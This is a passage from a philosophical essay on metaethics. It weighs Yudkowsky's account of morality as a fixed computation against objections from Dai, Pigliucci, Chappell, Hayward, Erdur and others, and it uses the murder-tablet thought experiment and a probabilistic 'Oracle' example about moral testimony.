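Wei Dai, who wrote on the same forum as Yudkowsky, objected to the word "logic" sixteen days later in *Morality Isn't Logical*. A mathematician who has checked a proof in a consistent system need not worry that someone will prove the opposite, but people constantly reverse moral arguments with other moral arguments. Dai suspects that someone reasoning about fairness may be on a random walk, and that the order of the arguments, or just the person's mood, affects the conclusion.

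Yudkowsky replied that he does not derive his moral conclusions from axioms. He appeals to reasons he hopes other people share, and claims only that a precise description of those reasons exists. Another commenter added that the followers of Pythagoras argued over irrational numbers without making arithmetic any less exact. This is a fair defence of the idea that morality could have a precise description, but it doesn't show that it has only one. Dai's worry about order is one Yudkowsky had conceded in 2008.

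In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2013) reviewed both posts. He thought Dai's idea of logic was too narrow, because logicians also study inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects mathematical proof. He is right, but this hardly helps with the problem of order, since we would also distrust an inductive method whose results depended on our mood.

Pigliucci thought Yudkowsky was "largely right" but disagreed on one important point, Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgment is logic "all the way down". He replied that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics can justify the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. In his view, biology provides the axioms, because morality makes sense only for social animals with certain needs.

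A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and Pigliucci disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, since Yudkowsky could agree that biology explains why humans care about this function and not the one about paperclips. Pigliucci doubted that Yudkowsky could consistently say so. I think he can, because what causes people to ask a question is different from what makes an answer correct. They would still disagree if Pigliucci means that human nature makes moral claims true. If everyone took the pill, Yudkowsky would say that killing was still wrong, while someone who takes moral axioms from human nature would need another reason to say so.

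### A tablet written in DNA

The earlier commenter saw no important difference between commands on a stone and intuitions in our DNA. Yudkowsky replies that his theory contains no instruction to obey DNA. Evolution produced brains that care about children, but a person who pulls a child off the tracks does it for the child's sake, not to obey her own genes.

Yudkowsky also doesn't tell people to trust their intuitions. He imagines a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. The man has reported an intuition but hasn't given an argument, which would be about the marriage itself, for example that it harms nobody if both partners consent. People can examine an intuition against everything else they value and reject it, which the tablet's reader cannot do with "Thou Shalt Murder".

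That answers the objection as the commenter put it, but there is a stronger version. Yudkowsky imagines aliens called the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of prime size. They would split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 and think nothing in the world mattered more. Yudkowsky says that pebble-sorting is arbitrary and saving lives is not. But as one reader pointed out, the same argument could be made for any set of goals. Someone could tell a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips that "good" means "maximises paperclips", and it would have no reason to doubt this.

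Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry but denies that it makes human morality arbitrary. When we call something arbitrary, we mean that it lacks a justification, and we use our own standards to decide what counts as one. By those standards, relieving suffering is justified and sorting pebbles isn't. He admits that this reasoning is circular, but says that no mind can avoid such circularity.

Kawall's argument about morality and its rival morality* also applies to Yudkowsky's view. Any reason he could give for following the human function already relies on that function. The moral realist has the same problem.

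### The open question

Moore's open question argument, which Obert used against Subhan, seems to threaten Yudkowsky's long question too.

Yudkowsky thinks "Why is happiness good?" leaves nothing to explain, because happiness is one of the things that "good" stands for. He compares it to asking "Why does 4 = 4?" rather than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?", which does leave something to explain. If we could write out both "right" and the long question in full, we would get the same enormous sentence twice, or "A=A". "Why is happiness good?" feels like an open question because nobody can see the whole sentence. In 2012, he added that it would still feel open even if someone showed us a complete description, because we can't read our own brains well enough to recognise it.

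This is a plausible explanation of the feeling, but it works only for people who share the function. Yudkowsky tells his reader that the function he describes "happens to be the same thing" that labels things right in the reader's own brain. One commenter replied that it might not be. The explanation also does not answer Clarke-Doane's version of the argument. Yudkowsky would say that "what should I do?" is the same long question, but Clarke-Doane holds that even a complete answer to it would not settle what to do.

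### Objective, just not universal

Several readers thought Yudkowsky was a moral relativist without admitting it. One of them, Allan Crossman, agreed that it is a matter of fact whether an act is good by the standards a particular person cares about. But he saw no objective way to show that one person's standards are more correct than another's without relying on those same standards. A commenter called Roko complained that there were now about six billion "rightnesses", one for each person.

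Yudkowsky answered that his theory is "real and objective, just not universal". The child is off the tracks whatever anyone believes or feels about it, and facts like this are what he means by "good". Roko was not persuaded, and said that if Yudkowsky had started with different beliefs, he would have built a different question out of them and called that one objective.

Both of them have a point. A typical relativist says that slavery was right for the societies that approved of it. Yudkowsky's theory implies that it was wrong there too, and that those who approved were mistaken or were not talking about right and wrong. But in his theory, what the word "right" refers to depends on the speaker's mind, so a speaker with a different mind could use the same word to say something else that was also true. Relativists have always said that the meaning depends on the speaker in this way, and calling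 the function "objective" doesn't change that.

### Bob and Sally

If people's functions differ, they may be talking past each other. The philosopher Richard Chappell raised this objection with an example in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means only that his own standards prohibit abortion, Sally can agree that they do, and the disagreement disappears. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

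Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that Bob may not know what his own standards imply. Bob's morality is more like a short computer program whose result its author could never guess than like a list of opinions. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or be confused about consciousness. He may also have rejected his religious upbringing as a guide without noticing that it still sways him. So if Bob and Sally share a standard, or have standards similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, they really do disagree about what that answer is, and at least one of them is wrong.

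If two people's moral standards differ enough, Yudkowsky says, they are wrong to think that they disagree. He compares them to a machine that makes paperclips and one that makes pencils, which do different things without disputing anything. He considers this an extreme thing to say about another human being. In his view, even a psychopath shares our standard if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him.

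Chappell was not satisfied, because he thinks that Bob and Sally disagree even if no argument could ever move either of them. He thinks moral claims aim at standards that all fully reasonable people share, so a stubborn person can be wrong even if nothing will ever convince him of it.

The reply covers most real disputes, in which people appeal to the same considerations and often change their minds, but it is weaker where they don't. One reader imagined two people who know all the facts and have heard all the arguments, but one still wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible and the other still wants to act only on rules that everyone could follow. Yudkowsky expects such cases to be rare because humans share a psychology. But people with the same psychology can still end up with different values, and he offers little evidence that they would eventually agree.

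### Command and counsel

Yudkowsky's account may also leave out morality's authority. Suppose a guard is beating a prisoner and a passer-by shouts "Stop!" She is making a demand that she thinks he has no right to ignore, not advising him on how to get what he wants or telling him what he would want if he thought harder. Hobbes called this the difference between command and counsel.

Under Yudkowsky's theory, her claim that the beating is wrong is true even if the guard would still enjoy cruelty after hearing every argument. But the theory doesn't obviously give her the standing to demand anything of him. If the guard's standard is different, she describes his act correctly by a standard he has no reason to care about.

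External morality has the same difficulty. If the beating were wrong by a standard independent of all minds, the guard would be making a mistake, but a mistake doesn't generally give other people the right to give orders to whoever made it. A historian who gets a date wrong doesn't have to obey her colleagues. Yudkowsky could add to his long question that prisoners are entitled to demand that nobody beat them, which would make authority part of what "right" stands for. A guard with a different standard would still be unmoved. If authority is real only when the guard is able to recognise it, then a morality that humans might be unable to recognise has no authority over them either.

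## Does refusing the tablet count against moral realism?

Not every reader of *The Moral Void* refused the tablet. One commenter said he would follow it because "that's what 'morality' means", and he gave his intuition about pain the same standing as "Killing is good" and "If I believe hard enough, it will change reality". Another hoped to have "the moral courage" to kill babies if it were inherently right.

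These readers made a serious argument that morality often requires people to override their feelings. One complained that Yudkowsky's own blog had shown that people feel much the same about rescuing ten men as about rescuing a million, and that he had told readers to "shut up and multiply" rather than trust those feelings. Another mentioned a dilemma familiar on the blog, whether one person should suffer fifty years of torture to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Adding up the harms favours the torture, and anyone who dislikes that answer could also ask why they should listen to it. A third thought that refusing the tablet amounted to rejecting any proof whose conclusion you dislike.

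This would be a good objection if the tablet contained a proof. The arithmetic about rescue appeals to something the reader already cares about, the lives of the people in danger, and shows that his feelings don't track how many there are. The tablet only asserts "Pain Is Good", without appealing to anything he cares about. One commenter drew a comparison with the Banach–Tarski theorem, on which a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians accept this astonishing result because they can follow the proof. Likewise, a person can reject a bare inscription and still accept a moral conclusion he hates if an argument leads to it.

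### A tablet against slavery

A slaveholder in 1800 might find a tablet that reads "Slavery Is Wrong". He would have preferred a different inscription, so he takes Yudkowsky's advice and does what he would have written himself. He has then used the thought experiment to keep a terrible morality, even though the tablet was right. A commenter argued more generally that someone with "messed up" desires could never learn better this way, since he could ask "why should I even listen?" of a morality that told him to save lives.

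Moral realists can easily say that the slaveholder is mistaken, however many of his neighbours agree with him. Hayward (2019) notes in *Immoral realism* that, on their view, the whole human race may once have been mistaken.

The slaveholder didn't need a tablet to learn that slavery is wrong. The people he enslaved could have told him what it did to them, and he could have asked himself whether he would accept the same treatment. His fault is that he ignores them, and he would still be ignoring them if he freed them only because of a tablet. If an inscription alone changed his mind, an opposite inscription would change it back. An inscription that gives no argument should at most make him re-examine his reasons.

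This reply doesn't cover a slaveholder who listens to every argument and remains unmoved. On Yudkowsky's theory of a fixed computation, he may be answering a different question from ours. A realist can say he is wrong about the same question, which is an advantage of realism.

### Would a good tablet explain anything?

Yudkowsky's tablets have horrible answers on them, but Erdur makes a related objection in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* that applies even to a tablet with the right answers. Neither she nor Hayward cites Yudkowsky.

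Erdur begins with a man who kills an attacker. Suppose the killing was not wrong. Someone who thinks it was permissible because it happened on a Tuesday, rather than because it was self-defence, has reached the right verdict but has still made a moral mistake about the reason. We can then ask why self-defence matters, and a follower of Kant might answer that everyone could act on the principle of killing to save one's own life. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach the question of what makes anything right or wrong.

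Erdur takes realists to answer that last question by saying that genocide is wrong ultimately because an independent reality dictates that it is. She thinks this is the same kind of mistake as the one about Tuesday. Genocide is wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss it causes, whether or not anything independent confirms it.

She doesn't think human disapproval makes genocide wrong either. She advises against giving more reasons when any further reason would weaken the case.

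Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that Erdur has confused two kinds of "why" question. He imagines Moses asking Newton why an object has stayed at rest. Newton says that no force has acted on it, and cites the law of inertia. When Moses asks why the law makes a difference, Newton says, "Because an independent reality dictates that it does." This answer adds nothing to the physics, and would be informative only if Moses had asked whether the law is really part of the universe or just a useful construct. Realism is likewise a claim about what sort of fact the wrongness of genocide is, and does not compete with suffering as the reason genocide is wrong.

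Blanchard's reply seems right. A realist can say that the suffering genocide causes makes it wrong, whatever anyone thinks. But the realist must then stop seeing morality as a verdict from outside, a conclusion the Euthyphro dilemma already suggested.

### Three conditionals

Hayward's objection is about when people should change their minds. Two men may be equally devoted to their partners, but if one of them would stop caring should his partner gain weight, he is the worse partner even if she never does. We judge people partly by the conditions they attach to their commitments. Hayward compares three such conditions:

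- A fan of the Mets baseball team: "If the Mets lose tonight, nothing matters."
- Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*: "If God is dead, then everything is permitted."
- The philosopher Derek Parfit: if there are no non-natural moral truths, nothing matters.

Nobody means the first one seriously, and anyone who did would be treating other people terribly. Hayward thinks the second shows contempt for people, whose needs and pains are the same whether or not God exists. He thinks the third is just as bad. Non-natural facts cause nothing, so his partner's distress, their history together and his promises to her would be the same without them. He would be betraying her if he stopped caring about her on learning that there were no such facts.

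A non-naturalist can answer that "I ought to comfort my partner" is a non-natural truth, so if there were no such truths, it would not be true that the speaker ought to comfort her. This is no more sinister than saying that she doesn't matter if nobody in his family matters. Hayward replies that whether non-natural facts exist and whether to comfort someone in pain are questions that call for different evidence. A theory's simplicity is relevant to the first but should have no bearing on the second.

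He also suspects that many non-naturalists would keep their morals and change their theory if they stopped believing in non-natural facts, but he asks why they needed non-naturalism if another theory would do. This question is awkward for Parfit, who wrote that without such truths there would be "no point" in trying to make good decisions. It is less so for someone who accepts non-naturalism only as the best account of what moral claims are about. Blanchard makes a similar point about realists who would no longer stand their ground in moral arguments if realism were false, since they can drop that commitment and remain realists.

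### Could the murder tablet be true?

Realists can also answer Hayward by comparing morality to arithmetic. If basic moral truths are necessary, as arithmetical truths are, no murder tablet could be true. There is then no possible situation in which the realist ought to obey one, or in which his partner stops mattering because the non-natural facts have disappeared.

Erdur and Hayward both deny that this settles the matter. Erdur imagines someone who says that genocide is wrong because two and two make four. That sum could not have been different, but it has nothing to do with genocide. Her example shows that a necessary fact can be irrelevant, though Blanchard's distinction still answers her charge that realists give the wrong reason.

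Hayward argues that we judge people by their attitudes even to impossible cases. Unicorns with magical powers can't exist, but there is something brutish about a person willing to torture one. More importantly, we can't always be sure of a necessary truth. If non-natural moral facts exist, they may exist necessarily, but a philosopher could still come to believe there are none. Hayward thinks she needs a plan for how to act if that happens, just as he plans not to sacrifice Isaac even if he comes to believe in God.

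This is a fair point. The reply from necessity implies that no tablet endorsing murder could be true, but it leaves open what a realist should believe on finding one that seems reliable.

### Immoral or irrational?

The philosopher Matthew Bedke turns that situation into a dilemma. Suppose a non-naturalist learns which acts have some non-natural property. If she revises her moral views to fit, she does something immoral. Chappell's *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019) quotes Bedke comparing this to deciding whether someone's pain matters by checking how the winds are blowing on Mars. If she ignores the information, she is irrational, because she believes her moral views are about non-natural properties and has just learned which acts have them.

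Bedke also imagines God handing out magic spectacles that make non-natural properties visible. Chappell, the critic of Yudkowsky's account of moral disagreement, replies in *The Moral Relevance of Non-Natural Properties* (2014) that what the wearer should conclude depends on what she sees. If she sees a ghostly ectoplasm clinging to some acts, she has no reason to think it is goodness. But if she sees goodness itself and recognises it as goodness, it could hardly be irrelevant to what she thinks is good.

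He also rejects the comparison with the winds on Mars. Non-naturalists don't think pain needs an extra property to count as bad. The pain explains why the state is bad, and badness is "what the pain is qualifying for, not what does the qualifying".

Suppose next that an oracle announces that neither pleasure nor pain has any non-natural property. Chappell would still believe that pain is bad and would give up non-naturalism, because he is more confident that pain is bad than he is about any theory of morality. He compares his position to that of people who believe consciousness is not physical. If an oracle told them that there are no non-physical properties, they should change their theory of consciousness rather than conclude that they have never been conscious.

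David Enoch, a non-naturalist, defends this response with an example from outside ethics. A person may believe, because of a general theory about minds, that if he has no brain, he has no thoughts. But if doctors scanned his head and found it empty, he would drop the theory rather than conclude that he had never had a thought. Philosophers call such conditionals "junk knowledge", because one can know them but cannot use them to learn that their second half is true. Enoch thinks that "if there are no non-natural properties, no action is wrong" is another such conditional.

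Enoch's answer works well for torture, where the moral belief is far more secure than the theory. Bedke replies that on some other moral questions, a non-naturalist is less sure of her moral view than of her theory. On those questions she would have to use the conditional and change her moral view.

Chappell accepts this and sees nothing wrong with it. His example is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He doesn't hold this view but takes it seriously. If a reliable Oracle described a non-natural property that fitted his moral beliefs closely but fitted prioritarianism even better, he would conclude that she was talking about a moral property and that prioritarianism was probably correct.

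He adds that the puzzle arises for every theory of morality. If an Oracle listed everything that falls under one of your concepts, and the list matched your beliefs about what is bad with one exception, you would have to ask whether the concept was badness and, if so, whether to change your mind about the exception. Yudkowsky would face the same questions if someone handed him a printout and said it gave the results of his fixed computation.

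Golub (2021), in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, defends minimal realism, which may avoid the problem. Minimal realists treat claims such as "slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" as moral claims, not as reports about a further realm, so they have no separate metaphysical fact for their morals to depend on. Hayward doubts that a realism this relaxed is coherent unless it borrows from views that realists reject. Golub thinks more robust non-naturalists may also have good answers, depending on how they form their metaphysical beliefs about morality.

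### The Oracle's die

Chappell has another version of the puzzle that lets us work out how far testimony should move a realist. The Oracle secretly rolls a 100-sided die. She uses the letter "F" to mean "bad" unless she rolls 100, in which case she uses it to mean something else. She then says which acts are F.

Suppose that she never makes mistakes, and that if "F" means something else, there is a 0.5 chance that she will call any given act "not F". Suppose also that you give a probability of one in a million to the claim that torture is not bad. She now says, "Torture is not F." This could have happened in two ways:

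- "F" means "bad", and torture really is not bad: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099
- "F" means something else, and torture happens not to be F: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The second is about 5,000 times more likely than the first, so she almost certainly rolled 100. The result is very different for a disputed claim that you had given a probability of 0.3, such as the claim that it is not bad to break a promise to someone who has died.

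| What the Oracle calls "not F" | Your earlier probability that it is not bad | Chance that "F" means "bad" | Your new probability that it is not bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Breaking a promise to the dead | 30% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

A moral realist can reject a tablet that commands murder if he is more confident that murder is wrong than that the tablet is a reliable guide to right and wrong. He can do this without treating his own wishes as the source of morality, and he can still learn from other people about moral questions on which he is unsure.

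The slaveholder can do the same calculation, however. If he gives a probability of one in a million to the claim that slavery is bad, he will dismiss an Oracle who says that slavery is F. People can use the calculation to combine testimony with the beliefs they already have, but not to check whether those beliefs were reasonable. To check that, he needs to consider the reasons he has been ignoring.

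A critic of realism could also use the torture figure. The probability that torture is not bad is still tiny, but it is about 200 times higher than before. If a second Oracle with her own die and her own word agreed with the first, it would rise to about 4%, and a third would bring it to about 89%. Anyone who heard three Oracles recommend torture would probably suspect a shared fault or a trick instead, which the calculation leaves out. But enough testimony of the right kind could in principle change the mind of anyone who is less than certain that torture is bad.

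Some philosophers think this is the strongest form of the moral objection, because it only requires someone to become slightly less sure that torture is wrong, for a reason that has nothing to do with the victims, and not to infer that torture is fine. They also point out that the objection applies to more than non-naturalism, because evidence of this kind could in principle bear on most theories of what morality is. One possible answer is to let our firmest moral beliefs count for or against theories of morality, but never let those theories count against those beliefs.

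This fits the way most people would treat the Oracle, but someone who adopts the rule can never discover through philosophy that nothing matters, even if that is true. The rule also needs some way to decide which moral beliefs deserve protection, since the slaveholder would claim it for his own.

This reasoning doesn't justify rejecting a tablet that is true by stipulation. The belief that torture is bad survived the calculation only because there was a 1% chance that "F" meant something else. If "F" certainly means "bad" and the Oracle is never wrong, it follows that torture is not bad, however unlikely this seemed before. The only exception is someone who had given that conclusion a probability of exactly zero, since his calculation would then require dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. A realist who says he can't make sense of the supposition that murder is right is in roughly this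 position.

A reader may still feel that he would refuse to murder anyone, whatever we stipulate. That feeling is compatible with realism, even with non-naturalism. Chappell thinks that good people act because of what makes an act right or wrong, such as the victim's suffering, and not out of devotion to rightness itself. We would therefore expect a decent person to recoil from the killing before thinking about its moral status, whether or not realism is true. Hayward, who thinks it immoral to make our commitments depend on non-natural facts, grants that his argument doesn't show that no such facts exist.
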